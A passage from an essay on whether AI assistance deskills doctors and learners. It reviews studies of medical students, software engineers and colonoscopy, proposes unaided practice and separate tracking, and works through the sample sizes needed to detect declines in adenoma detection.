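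Wei and Wang (2026), in *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students' clinical reasoning*, surveyed 648 Chinese students three times, about four weeks apart, to look for a longer-term connection between the two. The first questionnaire asked how much students depended on AI, including how uncomfortable they felt without it, and the last asked how they reasoned about diagnoses. Students who depended more on AI reported weaker reasoning. A student whose dependence score was one standard deviation higher tended to score about a third of a standard deviation lower on reasoning (β = −0.320).

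AI may have weakened these students' reasoning, but students who already reasoned poorly may also have turned to AI for help. A third factor could also explain both. A student with little confidence, for example, might report that she needs AI and reasons badly, even if her diagnoses are as good as anyone's. Asking about dependence before asking about reasoning doesn't solve the problem. A student who already reasoned poorly in February could depend on AI then and report weak reasoning in April, even if AI had no effect on her reasoning. Wei and Wang make much the same point, and note that they didn't measure reasoning at the start.

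The questionnaire also relied on students' descriptions of their own thinking and did not test whether they could diagnose a patient. All 648 students completed all three rounds, which is unusual for an online survey. To show that AI causes the weakness, researchers would have to test students' reasoning, randomly give some of them AI, and test everyone again later without it.

### Software engineers who learned less

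*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes an experiment of that kind, a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers carried out a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half were also told to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%.

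The gap is 17 percentage points, or a quarter of the other group's score, though some papers report it as "17% lower". According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the effect was 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.010), and the engineers with AI didn't finish significantly faster. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 52 people took part. A 95% confidence interval calculated from these figures runs from about 4 to 30 percentage points.

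Engineers who used AI did especially badly on questions that asked them to find the error in a piece of code. They had missed the skill they would most need to supervise the assistant, and doctors need the same skill to review an AI's answers. But the trial covered one short session on material that was new to the engineers, so it is evidence of never-skilling and provides little evidence about whether experts forget what they already know.

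How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports, based on screen recordings, that engineers who engaged with the AI's work kept more of their learning than those who delegated the task to it. The engineers chose their own approach, so those who engaged may have been more motivated or more capable to begin with.

The same paper describes a trial with the opposite overall result, in which Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave an AI assistant to some of 211 participants. The assistant raised their scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Participants who had asked it to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another group of trials, with 1,222 participants in all, AI lowered later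 unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. These comparisons between styles of use have the same weakness as the engineers' recordings, but their results agree. It is sensible for a medical student to ask an AI tool why low sodium suggests adrenal failure, and to be wary of asking it for the diagnosis.

### Practising without the tool

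If unaided practice maintains skill, hospitals can schedule it. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend periods in which doctors work with the AI switched off, either on real patients or in simulation. But switching off a helpful tool may be unfair to the patients. For written questions, a doctor can avoid this problem by writing down her own answer, then reading the AI's before she acts on either. Answering first can also be a safety measure, but here it lets her practise recalling what she knows and forming her own answer, which she wouldn't do if she only read the AI's. For colonoscopy, she could practise on recorded examinations in which the adenomas' positions are known.

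Practice also needs feedback, which should come from what happened to the patient wherever possible, because a doctor who checks her answers against the AI's will learn its mistakes too. A hospital could collect cases in which surgery, a biopsy or six months of follow-up settled the diagnosis, and ask each doctor to work through a few every month.

In AAMC's article, the physician Robert Wachter notes that airline pilots must pass a simulator test every six months, and suggests that AI tools could occasionally test or coach their users. A tool might withhold its answer to one question in 20 until the doctor had typed her own. A doctor who asks 20 questions a week would then get about 50 practice cases a year, which would take her a few minutes each week. The tool would have to answer urgent questions immediately.

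Students need much more unaided work than experienced doctors, because they are still building their skills. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* lists oral examinations, observed consultations and tests without reference material as ways to check what a learner can do alone. ICT&health's *Experts warn* (2025) reports a proposal from the University of Missouri that teachers grade the reasoning as well as the answer, and give students deliberately flawed AI responses to accept, correct or reject. Working with flawed responses should especially help prevent mis-skilling, as long as the teacher reveals the flaws afterwards.

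Hospitals should also record aided and unaided performance separately, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend. A department that looks only at its results with AI could see them improve every year while its doctors got worse at working without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people performed better with AI than they did after it was taken away. Those who had asked for its help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

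No trial has yet shown that a programme like this preserves clinical skill. Mori told Lenharo that there is currently "no established solution against deskilling". The case for such a programme rests on what psychologists know about practice and on its low cost.

### How many procedures reveal a decline

Tracking unaided performance is harder than it sounds, because even a serious decline is difficult to tell from chance. Suppose a department wants to detect a fall in the ADR from 28% to 22%, about the size of the Polish one. The usual formula for the number of procedures needed in each period is

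n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With these rates,

n = 7.84 × (0.2016 + 0.1716) / 0.0036 ≈ 813

so the department needs about 813 unaided colonoscopies before AI and another 813 after. The Polish study had 795 and 648, which gave it roughly a 75% chance of detecting a fall of this size.

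A single doctor has far fewer colonoscopies to judge by. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 unaided colonoscopies each in the first period and 34 in the second. If a doctor's true adenoma detection rate fell from 28% to 22%, she would expect to find adenomas in about 12 patients before and seven or eight after. The 95% margin of error on her change would be about 19 percentage points either way. More than a quarter of doctors with such a decline would appear to have stayed level or improved, and more than a quarter of those whose skill hadn't changed would appear to have fallen by six points or more.

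Such figures can be misleading. One of the experienced Norwegian doctors almost doubled their detection rate, from 14.3% before AI to 27.7% after it, but found polyps in 13 patients in each phase (13 of 91 and 13 of 47). At ten unaided colonoscopies a week, a doctor would need more than three years to complete two periods of 813, and by then her patients, equipment and experience would all have changed. She can't notice the decline herself either, since she doesn't see the adenomas she misses.

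A department can pool its doctors' results, which shows whether the group is declining but not which doctors are. Testing doctors on recorded examinations requires fewer cases. If 35% of patients have an adenoma, a doctor whose ADR falls from 28% to 22% has gone from detecting adenomas in 80% of those patients to about 63%. When every recording in the test contains an adenoma, the doctor's score falls by this larger amount, and the formula gives about 107 recordings per round instead of 813 patients. Most of the reduction comes from leaving out patients without adenomas.

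People try harder when they know someone is watching, so a test would detect a loss of ability but might miss a loss of attention, which may be what happened in Poland. Using both the test and unaided ADR could separate the two. If doctors do as well as ever on the recordings while their unaided ADR falls, they can still recognise an adenoma but have stopped searching as carefully, and more training in what adenomas look like won't help.

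### Skills that can safely lapse

Some skills aren't worth this effort. Wachter, for example, can no longer read a map and doesn't mind. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes a conference where the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalled worrying that young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening it.

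This is one surgeon's recollection, and it leaves out what happened to patients in the meantime or to those who still needed open surgery. Keyhole surgeons also still operate themselves, so they keep their knowledge of anatomy and their judgement while the technique changes. A doctor who lets AI choose the diagnosis gives up some of that judgement. Lenharo describes a less reassuring precedent, a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

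van de Sande and colleagues prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". An endoscopist whose AI reliably spots growths might spend her attention on making sure that the camera covers the whole bowel. They argue that this is harmful only if nobody preserves the abilities that doctors need when the AI is missing, faulty or misleading.

The effect of AI on the ADR depends heavily on how often it is unavailable. In the US study that Calafiore reports, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies, the ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at centres that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that didn't, a difference of about five points between the two changes. If AI adds five points whenever it is on, and relying on it lowers the ADR by six points whenever it is off, a centre that uses it for half of its procedures is half a point worse off than before, while one that uses it for 95% gains about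 4.5 points. The two effects balance when the AI is on for about 55% of procedures. If the Polish decline is real, a hospital does better in the long term to use AI nearly all the time, with a small, planned share of unaided practice, than to switch back and forth.

A doctor can safely let a skill lapse if the tool that replaces it is nearly always available, its failures are obvious, and she doesn't need the skill to judge its work. Long division meets these conditions, as long as she can still see that a dose is ten times too high. Remembering the exact percentages from a trial also meets them, because she can look them up. Naming the likely causes of a symptom doesn't, even if the AI is always available, because a doctor who can't do it won't notice when the AI leaves one out.

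To supervise an AI tool, a doctor must be able to take a history and examine the patient, since the tool depends on what she finds. Before she sees the tool's answer, she needs a rough idea of the right one, including which diagnoses would be dangerous to miss and what range of doses is plausible. She must also be able to read a trial's methods and judge whether the trial applies to her patient, and to manage emergencies unaided, because there may be no time to consult the tool. The surgeon treating the man with the broken hip needed to know that failing kidneys can make an ordinary dose dangerous, but she could have done without most of what she once knew about heart failure trials.
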